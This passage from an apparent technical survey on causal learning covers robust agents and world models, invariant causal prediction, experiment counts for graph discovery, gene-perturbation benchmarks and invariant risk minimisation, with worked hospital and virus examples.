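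Robustness to fewer shifts requires much less causal knowledge. If every shift in the virus example sets exposure to high or low, with no mixtures, the agent only has to know that infection is more likely than not when exposure is high and less likely than not when it is low. It does not need to know the exact probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, or how common high exposure is. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

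The proof also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. The post *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* criticises this as a poor model of an agent, because real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the same world, whereas this one receives the intervention as an input from outside the causal graph. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder. An agent that can adapt without being told the shift could also be told and ignore the information, so the theorem still applies.

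The reply is correct, but few agents can achieve low regret without being told about the shift. In the virus example, an agent that observes nothing must behave the same way under do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1), so its regret is at least 0.5 under one of them. An agent that isn't told about the shift can have low regret only if its observations reveal enough about it. A predictor that handles one patient at a time, with no data from the new hospital, will often lack this information.

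Even the causal predictor fails the regret test, because the minimax theorem bounds its worst-case error but not the gap between its error and that of the best predictor for each environment. In the earlier example with a laboratory measurement, the causal predictor's error in the training environment was five times the best predictor's. The necessity theorems therefore don't show that a system with low worst-case error must contain a causal model.

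### Agents that change their environment

The assumption that decisions leave the environment unchanged suits classification but excludes most problems in control and reinforcement learning. A self-driving car, for instance, affects the traffic around it. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves an extension and applies it to sequences of decisions in environments that the agent observes only partially.

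The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier short paper needs an agent with zero regret and an observer who already knows which variables the decision directly affects. It recovers the mechanisms of the other chance variables but not of the directly affected ones, so the recovered causal model omits how the agent's actions directly affect the world.

The algorithm can also use one agent to help another. In an example with two agents that share a utility function, querying the first shows that a variable the second observes is irrelevant to the outcome. The second agent can then ignore that variable.

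### The exceptions to "almost all"

Theorems 1 and 2 hold for "almost all" models, meaning the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters. One kind of exception is a model in which a variable affects the spread of an outcome but not its average, when only the average matters for the task. Shifts in that variable never change the best decision, so the agent's behaviour carries no information about it.

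The theorems give no guarantee for designed systems such as the thermostat or a board game with deterministic rules, although the conclusion may still hold for them. When regret is nonzero, systems close to an exception matter too, because the observer cannot detect effects that almost cancel.

### What the agent has to represent

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the full policy can use it to answer every question they could answer with the model. This equivalence does not establish whether the agent itself contains anything like a model.

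*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* makes this objection, arguing that to say a mind has a world model is to make a claim about its internal structure, while the theorems concern only behaviour. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer chooses. Questioning a person about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness would produce a different graph from questioning the same person about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. The post concludes that the method reveals the causal beliefs implied by an agent's choices over a given set of variables, and considers this a valuable result in itself.

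In the virus example, an agent could consist of a stored list of switching points (5/7, 5/9, 5/6 and so on) and a rule for comparing q with them. The observer can calculate the infection rate from 5/7, but the agent never does. In a realistic environment, the list would be too long to store, so a compact agent would need some way to generate its entries. A causal model would do this, but the theorems do not prove that it is the only way.

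The post compares the result to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that someone with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if maximising a utility function. The theorem doesn't show that the person stores one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper about agents with many goals, identifies an important difference from theorems of this type. Those theorems assign beliefs to an agent because it is consistent, and the beliefs may be false. Even an agent that acts at random can be assigned beliefs and a utility function. The results on regret assume that the agent is competent in the true environment, so the model the observer recovers must be approximately true.

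Richens and colleagues also concede that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. To find out what a particular network represents, researchers usually look inside it, editing an internal feature and checking whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, since expecting sensible behaviour after such an edit comes close to assuming that the network has a causal model.

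Both papers contrast their results with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem proves that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator that is no more complex than necessary always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. This is weaker than the claim people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. A regulator that takes the same action in every state satisfies the theorem's condition but would not ordinarily count as a model. Richens and Everitt present their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

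### Transportability and the causal hierarchy

Earlier work had already connected causal knowledge with changes of environment. Transportability theory, which Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed, determines when results from one population can be carried over to another. Its simplest formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where P refers to the population studied, P\* to the new one, and z to a characteristic such as age. Suppose that in a trial, a drug cured 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, and that 70% of the patients were younger. The overall cure rate was then 71%. In a population where only 30% are younger, the formula predicts 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%.

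This reweighting is valid only if the drug works equally well in both populations for patients of the same age, and the causal graph has to justify that assumption. If z were blood pressure after treatment instead of age, reweighting would generally give the wrong answer, because the drug may affect blood pressure.

Transportability theory takes causal knowledge as its input, so it cannot show that an agent needs such knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that deep learning also relies on many assumptions that no causal graph expresses, and that these might be enough for good decisions in practice. A proof that causal knowledge is necessary must therefore cover agents that use these assumptions, and theirs does because it places no restriction on how the agent arrives at its policy.

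The causal hierarchy has three levels of question: what someone would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened if things had been different. In 2022, Bareinboim and colleagues set out the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost all causal models, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. The three models of X and Y with the same joint normal distribution illustrate this for the first two levels.

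This does not settle whether good decisions require a causal model. Answering every question about interventions requires one, but only because the full set of answers is a causal model. Good decisions seem to require less, since the agent only has to know which decision is best. Theorem 1 shows that knowing the best decision under enough interventions is sufficient to recover the answers to all questions about interventions.

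Some transfer problems therefore contain a hidden causal discovery problem. Suppose the agent in the virus example learns the joint distribution of exposure and infection from i.i.d. records and is then told of the intervention do(X = 0). If exposure causes infection, 70% of patients are now uninfected and the best decision is D = 0. If infection causes exposure, 60% of patients are still infected and the best decision is D = 1. The records fit both cases equally well. The agent minimises its worst-case regret by choosing D = 0 two-thirds of the time, but its regret is still 0.13 in each case.

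More unlabelled data from the same environment would not help here, but unlabelled data from new environments might. As Richens and Everitt note, if Y causes X, an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X, so the features alone can reveal the causal direction. The theorems also require the agent to end up with the right causal model, but that model can come partly from a correct assumption built into the learning method rather than from the training data alone.

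### New goals instead of new environments

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and these transition probabilities make up the world model.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability of success. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n above 1, such an agent's policy determines an estimate of each transition probability p with an error of at most

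√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

As in the earlier proof, the observer offers a choice and looks for the point at which the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose a robot's attempts at a repair succeed with unknown probability p. The observer asks the robot to make 100 attempts and to achieve either at most r successes or more than r. The robot's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. As r increases, an optimal robot switches to the "at most r" goal near the median number of successes. If it switches at about r = 35, then p is about 0.35.

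For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. The guarantee is weak unless the agent can pursue very long goals. If it can, its model can be accurate even if it fails often, since the bound at depth 1,001 is only 0.07 when δ = 0.9.

By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next step can choose well if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

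They also tried a simplified version of the extraction algorithm on trained agents, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The original theorem applies only to agents that never randomise. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this condition for δ below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, an agent could choose between the two options by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that do not randomise, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

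The extension to partially observed environments is less informative than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent in such an environment can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. The proof also relies on delay not being penalised. After its first action, the agent can do no better than move at random until it reaches the right state, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered.

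A model of this kind need not be fully causal. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two parts, X and Y, where X influences Y within a single time step. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but almost any such probabilities are compatible with both X → Y and Y → X. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in its own environment without knowing the direction, but it needs to know the direction to adapt to an intervention on X. They conclude that generalising to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new goals.

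How much a causal model adds to a transition model depends on how finely the transition model divides time. If every influence takes at least one step and the agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities already show which earlier variables affect which later ones. A causal model adds the most when observations are far apart. A transition model of daily records, for example, may miss the order of events within a day.

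## Identifying the causes of a target from several environments

The theorems on robust agents do not show how to learn a causal model from data. In the simplest version of that task, an analyst wants to know which of several measured variables are causal parents of a target Y. Data from a single environment usually cannot identify the parents, but data from several environments can help, because the relation between Y and its causal parents stays the same across environments as long as nobody intervenes on Y. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a method that searches for sets of variables whose relation to Y is invariant and infers the parents from those sets.

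### Invariant causal prediction

In its linear form, invariant causal prediction (ICP) has three steps.

1. For every subset S of the candidates, including the empty set, test whether a single regression of Y on S fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at significance level α, for example 0.05.
3. Return the variables that belong to every subset kept.

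A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. The analyst has to know which environment each data point came from, but not what changed between environments or which variables an intervention affected.

The output contains only true parents of Y with probability at least 1 − α. The set of true parents is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If it is not rejected, the intersection of the accepted subsets can contain only true parents. The guarantee depends on this one test, so the analyst does not need to correct for the thousands of others. But the guarantee limits only false inclusions, so a method that always returned the empty set would also satisfy it.

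### The virus example with three hospitals

This example reuses the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ (exposure, severity and laboratory measurement), where X₁ has variance 1. Hospitals 1 and 2 are from the DRIG example, with measurement noise variances of 0.25 and 1.25. Hospital 3 is like hospital 1, except that its mean exposure is 1 instead of 0. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each subset.

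| Subset | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 (noisier measurement) | Hospital 3 (higher exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.89X₂ | 0.62X₂ | 0.11 + 0.89X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.20X₁ + 0.80X₂ | 0.56X₁ + 0.44X₂ | 0.20X₁ + 0.80X₂ |

With data from hospitals 1 and 2, both subsets that contain X₂ fail the test. The empty set passes, because severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, and {X₁} passes too. These two sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing. Adding hospital 3 makes the empty set fail, since severity is higher there. Only {X₁} now passes, so ICP returns X₁.

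Hospital 2 isn't needed to identify X₁ as a parent of Y. With only hospitals 1 and 3, the subsets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, and their intersection is still {X₁}. An environment that disturbs an effect of Y can rule that variable out as a parent, but it doesn't help find the parents.

### When the method finds every parent

Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normal noise, unlimited data reveal all the parents of Y if each variable other than Y is the sole target of an intervention in some environment. A single extra environment is also enough if it changes the noise of every variable by independent random amounts. Intervening on just one parent of Y is almost always enough if all the other parents have arrows into it.

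Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give a formula for what ICP returns with unlimited data. Draw the environment as a variable E with arrows to everything it changes directly. If there are no hidden common causes, faithfulness holds and E does not act directly on Y, the output is

PA(Y) ∩ ( CH(E) ∪ PA( AN(Y) ∩ CH(E) ) )

where PA, CH and AN stand for parents, children and ancestors. ICP therefore finds a parent of Y in two cases: when the environment changes that parent directly, or when the parent also influences another cause of Y that the environment changes directly.

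The formula can easily return the empty set. Suppose household size W affects exposure X₁, and hospitals differ only in the size of their patients' households, so the graph is E → W → X₁ → Y. The distribution of severity Y then differs between hospitals, but conditioning on either W or X₁ makes Y independent of the hospital E. Both {W} and {X₁} therefore pass, and because their intersection is empty, ICP identifies no cause.

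Mogensen and colleagues propose returning ancestors of the target instead of its parents. Their method returns the union of all invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set. In the household example this gives W and X₁, both of which influence severity. The output always contains ICP's output and, unlike it, is always an invariant set, so it can also be used for prediction. The guarantee is weaker, however, because wrongly accepting a set can add a variable that is not an ancestor to the union, whereas the same error can only remove variables from ICP's output. The ancestry guarantee therefore holds only with enough data for the tests to detect sets that are not invariant.

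### Violated assumptions and low power

If a hidden variable influences both Y and a parent, or if an intervention reaches Y itself, the true parents may fail the test. Often every other subset fails as well, and ICP returns nothing. Peters and colleagues show that if some wrong set passes, the output still contains only ancestors of Y under further assumptions. This makes the method fairly safe, but an empty output is hard to interpret because it can mean that the environments were too similar, the interventions acted on the wrong variables, or the model was wrong.

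In simulations with 100 settings, ICP kept the probability of a false inclusion at or below the chosen 5%, while every competing method had a probability of 40% or more in some settings. ICP was the best method at recovering the exact set of parents in 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, an older method that infers causal direction from non-normal noise.

An application to American schools shows how much uncertainty can remain. Peters and colleagues used data on 4,739 pupils to study what influences whether they earn a bachelor's degree. They created two environments by separating pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college from those who lived farther away. Such a split is valid as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the target. Of 8,192 subsets of the candidate variables, 1,565 passed the test. A variable's confidence interval has to cover its intervals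 from all of these subsets, and it excluded zero for only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

### Why the search is hard

With d candidates there are 2^d subsets, which is more than a billion for d = 30. The analyst can stop early if the empty set passes, because the output must then be empty, but a useful answer requires testing every subset. Common shortcuts are to assume that Y has only a few parents or to preselect candidates with an ordinary regression method. Preselection works only if it keeps the true parents.

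Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this computational burden in general if a standard conjecture in computer science holds. They consider two environments and give the algorithm the exact variances and covariances, so the difficulty doesn't come from limited data. The algorithm must decide whether some non-empty subset of variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. Two regressions are enough to check a proposed subset, but deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with d could also be used to solve many other problems for which computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The proof translates a standard logic problem, choosing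 true or false for each variable so that a formula is true, into a pair of environments.

The problem remains NP-hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the true parents. Mogensen and colleagues' formula is quick to evaluate, but it requires a known graph. Gu and colleagues contrast their result with sparse regression, where finding the best small set of predictors is also a combinatorial problem, but penalising large coefficients gives good predictions quickly. They prove that for invariance, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in the worst case. Real datasets may be easier.

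Gu and colleagues therefore propose an estimator for favourable cases. It minimises the pooled squared error plus a penalty

γ Σⱼ wⱼ |βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j and wⱼ is a bound on how much including that variable makes predictions differ between environments. At γ = 0 this is pooled least squares. For large γ it gives the causal coefficients, provided the variables have enough low-dimensional structure for weights based on small subsets to be informative. Values in between trade accuracy against robustness, much as in anchor regression.

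### Newer versions of the method

Ordinary ICP requires the mechanism of Y to be identical in every environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) lets the coefficients differ between environments and requires only that the noise in Y has the same distribution. Its example is a disease whose risk factors do more damage in countries with poor health care.

Suppose a fourth hospital is like hospital 1 except that exposure has twice as strong an effect. Every subset, including {X₁}, then fails the ordinary test. Mey and Castro's method fits a separate regression in each hospital and compares only the error variances. These are 1 and 1 for {X₁}, and 0.2 and 0.2 for {X₁, X₂}, so both sets pass. They are 2 and 5 for the empty set, and about 0.222 and 0.238 for {X₂}, so with enough data both of these sets fail and the method returns X₁. However, distinguishing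 0.222 from 0.238 takes several thousand patients per hospital, and with fewer the method would probably return nothing.

Mey and Castro prove that the parents of Y are identifiable for almost all parameter values, so changes in the mechanism of Y help identify them instead of violating an assumption. They call the assumption of identical noise arguably their strongest. Identifying the parents is also not enough for out-of-distribution prediction when coefficients vary freely, because knowing that X₁ is a parent doesn't determine how strongly it acts in the next hospital.

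*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2^d tests with one statistical model. The model has a coefficient for each candidate in every environment and treats these coefficients as draws from a common distribution. A candidate counts as an invariant predictor if its effect is clearly nonzero and hardly varies between environments. The method can handle more candidates than ICP, and the analyst can add prior knowledge, such as an expectation that few candidates matter.

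But the model regresses Y on all the candidates together, and the table of hospitals shows why this is risky. The coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are 0.20 and 0.80 in both hospital 1 and hospital 3, so X₂ passes although it is an effect of Y. Between hospitals 1 and 2, the coefficient of X₁ changes from 0.20 to 0.56, so X₁ fails although it is the true parent. The approach is safer if the analyst knows which variables are effects of Y and leaves them out.

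*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) still searches over subsets, but improves how the search is organised. It defines a score for how far a subset is from having the same coefficients and the same error in every environment. For each variable k, a solver finds the lowest-scoring subset that excludes k. If even this subset clearly fails, every invariant set must contain k, so k is a parent. With all three hospitals, the subsets without X₁ are the empty set and {X₂}. Both fail, so the method identifies X₁ as a parent. The subsets without X₂ include {X₁}, which passes, so the method makes no claim about X₂.

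The solver skips whole groups of subsets once it proves that none of them can beat the best one found so far. If the user stops it early, it reports how far from optimal the current answer could be. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, which is consistent with the hardness result. Zhang and colleagues report more power than ICP in simulations and on data from a controlled physical system. They attribute part of the gain to a stricter test, since ICP's comparison of errors can miss a change in coefficients. Their error control holds only approximately in finite samples. A second procedure in the same framework estimates the entire parent set when the environments are varied enough to identify it.

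### Learning the whole graph

Knowing which variables each experiment changed helps an analyst find every arrow in the causal graph, not only those into one target. If Y still depends on X after an experimenter randomises X, then X must cause Y, directly or through other variables. If observational data have already shown that X and Y are directly connected, the arrow between them must point from X to Y.

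The choice of intervention target affects how much of the causal graph an experiment can identify. The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, its reversal and the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ form one Markov equivalence class. Randomising X₂ identifies the graph in one experiment, because only X₃ responds in the chain, only X₁ in the reversed chain and both in the fork. Randomising X₁ cannot distinguish the reversed chain from the fork, because no other variable responds in either.

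Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments are needed to learn a graph over N variables, assuming no hidden variables, selection bias or feedback. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the bound is N − 1. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

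The logarithm comes from labelling the variables in binary. Eight variables, for example, get the labels 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one variable of the pair and leaves the other alone, which reveals the direction of any arrow between them. A fourth dataset, collected without interventions, shows which pairs have an arrow between them. For 1,024 variables, the count is 11 instead of 1,023. If an experiment can randomise at most 16 of them, Eberhardt and colleagues' formula gives 191.

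These numbers are counts of experiments, not samples. They are based on the assumptions that every independence test gives the right answer and that each intervention fully randomises its target, but laboratory interventions on genes often only weaken their target.

### Predicting the effects of yeast gene deletions

Gene experiments offer a rare chance to check causal claims, because researchers can intervene on a supposed cause and see whether the target responds. Peters and colleagues used measurements of 6,170 yeast genes in two environments, one made up of 160 unmodified samples and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When testing whether gene A influences gene B, they left out the strain without A, a third of the other strains, and any strain without B. They then checked the prediction against the strain without A, counting it as correct if deleting A pushed the activity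 of B into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

Six of the eight ICP predictions that could be checked were correct. A random guess would be correct 9.2% of the time, and the probability of getting more than four correct in eight random guesses is less than one in a thousand. None of the competing methods had more than two correct predictions among its top eight.

This is good evidence that the method's few positive claims deserve some trust, though eight is a small number. With a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, the method made 21 predictions, of which 9 were correct. The method also missed nearly all the effects. The deletions allow about nine million ordered pairs, and at a rate of 9.2%, hundreds of thousands of these would be effects. It missed so many partly because Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidates for each target and kept only results with a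 single cause. The check also counts indirect effects as correct, so it does not confirm that the six causes were parents.

### CausalBench

Much larger experiments became possible when biologists learned to suppress individual genes and measure gene activity cell by cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such datasets of human cells, with about 163,000 cells each and interventions on 622 and 383 genes. Theory suggests that interventional methods should have a large advantage on these datasets, because hundreds of genes each have a separate experiment.

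The true graph is unknown, so the benchmark relies mainly on two statistical measures. The first is how far turning down one gene shifts the activity of a gene it is predicted to affect, averaged over all predicted arrows. The second is the false omission rate, the share of gene pairs with no predicted path between them that still show a significant effect.

Methods that used the interventions did no better overall than methods that used only observational data. For example, GIES, which searches for the best-scoring graph using known intervention targets, did not outperform GES, its observational counterpart. Simple methods with no basis in causal theory performed best on both datasets. One was GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene's activity from the others. Most causal methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on small groups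 and merged the results. Any gene outside a group could therefore be a hidden common cause of genes within it. Gene regulation also contains feedback loops, which most of these methods cannot represent.

The organisers then held a contest. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning entries improved substantially on the earlier methods by making better use of interventions. One of the best entries ranked pairs of genes by testing directly whether turning down the first gene changed the distribution of the second gene's expression, and used GRNBoost's predictions to break ties and fill the gaps.

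This improvement is only limited evidence of progress in learning causal graphs. The benchmark holds out 20% of the cells for each intervention, so a method can measure an effect in the training cells and then be scored on the same effect in other cells. The organisers acknowledge that their measures cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones. A list of which genes respond to which interventions can therefore score very well without showing how the effects spread through the network.

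Sprengel and Velten (2026) published the most recent comparison, *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, in November. They tested six methods, including one of the contest's top performers, which calculates how much each gene's average activity changes under each intervention. In clean simulations with ten genes, two neural causal methods that use interventions scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a combined measure of precision and recall. The difference-in-means method from the contest scored 0.80, and GRNBoost2, which does not explicitly use interventions, scored 0.53. Interventional data can therefore give the advantage that theory predicts.

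The advantage disappeared under realistic conditions. When Sprengel and Velten simulated 40 genes with the measurement noise typical of single cells, the difference in means did best. It also tended to score highest on real data from melanoma cells, where many of the causal methods performed close to chance. On all 221 genes, the networks from different methods shared at most 4.8% of their arrows. As in the contest, the real-data measures favour a method that measures responses directly, as the difference in means does, so its high score does not show that it found the right graph. In the simulations, it wrongly drew arrows for indirect effects.

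Researchers have also tried to fill in missing interventions with predictions from large models. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding such predictions lowered the false omission rate of leading contest methods. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang ran four causal discovery algorithms on predictions from four other models and concluded that the predictions undermine recovery of the causal network. Both results could be true, because inflated effects would lead an algorithm to draw more arrows and so omit fewer real ones.

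## Learning invariant features from raw data

Invariant causal prediction chooses among measured variables, such as exposure or a laboratory result. Images don't come with a list of such variables. No single pixel causes the label "cow", and the properties that might matter, such as the animal's shape, are unknown functions of thousands of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extended the search for invariance to this kind of data by learning the features instead of selecting them.

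### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a predictor into two parts. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The method looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)
subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

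Here Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e. With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the constraint means that the expected value of Y given the features is the same in every environment, for all feature values the environments share. Suppose a green background indicates a cow 80% of the time in photographs from one country and 90% of the time in those from another. No classifier based on the background is optimal in both countries, so Φ has to discard the background.

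The problem has two levels, because checking each constraint means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the constraints with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The derivative measures how quickly the loss in an environment would change if we multiplied every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1. The penalty is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the loss in any environment.

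In the virus example, hospitals 1 and 2 differ only in how noisy the laboratory measurement is, and pooled least squares across them predicts 0.43X₁ + 0.57X₂. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is −0.16 in hospital 1, where scaling the predictions up would reduce the error, and 0.16 in hospital 2, where scaling them down would. Among linear predictors, only X₁ and the constant 0 have a derivative of zero in both hospitals. X₁ has the lower error, so a large λ leads IRMv1 to the causal predictor.

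### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built each example in three steps:

1. Label the image 0 if the digit is 0–4 and 1 if it is 5–9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

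A classifier that predicts from the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, while one that predicts from its colour is right 85% of the time in training but only 10% in testing.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

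The network trained with IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of the greyscale model's test accuracy, although its training objective did not specify that colour was the problem.

But this comparison favours IRMv1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. A user with no data from the new environment can't use test accuracy to choose settings. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. However, picking the network that did best on the training objective would have given a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

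### Invariant, causal and matched features

Suppose interventions can change any variable except Y, for which they can change only the amount of noise. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is then invariant across all the resulting environments if and only if it uses only the causal parents of Y and has the lowest possible worst-case error. This equivalence can fail when the learner sees only a few environments.

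In hospitals 1 and 3, which differ only in average exposure, the regression on both X₁ and X₂ is invariant, although X₂ is an effect of Y. Invariant causal prediction still returns only X₁, but IRM selects the most accurate invariant predictor and therefore also uses X₂. Its predictions could then be less accurate at a later hospital with worse laboratory equipment.

An invariant predictor can also leave out a cause. Suppose Y has two independent causes, and the second has the same distribution in every training environment. A predictor that uses only the first is then invariant in training but can fail when the second shifts. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) address this by learning two sets of features. Together, the sets must keep all the information about Y, and within each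 environment they must be independent given Y. Two causes of Y generally become dependent once Y is known, so all the causes end up in the same set. Salaudeen and Koyejo concede that the method can still fail if the effects of Y alone give an invariant predictor.

Many domain adaptation methods instead look for features whose distribution P(Φ(X)) is the same in every environment. In the hospital example, they would reject exposure because it is higher in hospital 3, even though exposure is the cause of Y and its relation to Y has not changed.

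Matching also limits accuracy when the share of positive labels changes. Suppose half the cases are positive in training and 90% in the new environment. A classifier built on matched features has to predict "positive" equally often in both. If it does so half the time, its accuracy in the new environment cannot exceed 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20%, which appears to be an error.) Other methods match the distribution of features separately for each label. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this could do as well as IRM on Colored MNIST, but it fails if the mix of digits changes between environments.

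They also suggest why ERM often works. People label photographs by looking at them, so the image causes the label. P(Y | X) should then be stable across environments, and ERM can learn it, although ERM may still fail on types of image missing from training. Invariance matters more when the target is not caused by the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

### More spurious features than environments

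In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which the label Y is 1 or −1 and the learner sees a mixture of two groups of features. The invariant features have the same relation to Y in every environment. The spurious features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on both Y and the environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so the failures they find do not come from small samples.

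If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor, apart from exceptional cases, when the number of training environments E exceeds the dimension d of the spurious features. When E is at most d and the spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a predictor that relies on spurious features.

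Suppose two spurious features, the brightness and hue of the background, have equal, independent noise. Their means are Y and 3Y in training environment 1, and 3Y and Y in training environment 2. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but the mean of their sum is 4Y in both environments, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both. IRM will use this sum because it reduces the training loss. In a test environment where the means are −Y and −3Y, that classifier tends to predict the wrong label. A third training environment in which both means equal Y would rule out the sum and every other linear combination of the two features.

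Images can have many spurious features, but most image datasets offer only a few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the invariance constraint and do better in training than the best invariant predictor if those features are informative enough.

Kamath and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for inputs that take finitely many values. Almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant across all environments, provided the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever distinguishes the environments, so that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough. The result is compatible with that of Rosenfeld and colleagues because a finite set of inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, so the learner cannot fine-tune a combination to the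 environments it has seen, as it can with brightness and hue. The theorem covers only the original form of IRM, with unrestricted classifiers.

### Failure far from the training data

If the mixture is nonlinear, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features close to the training data but, like a predictor trained with ERM, uses all the features everywhere else.

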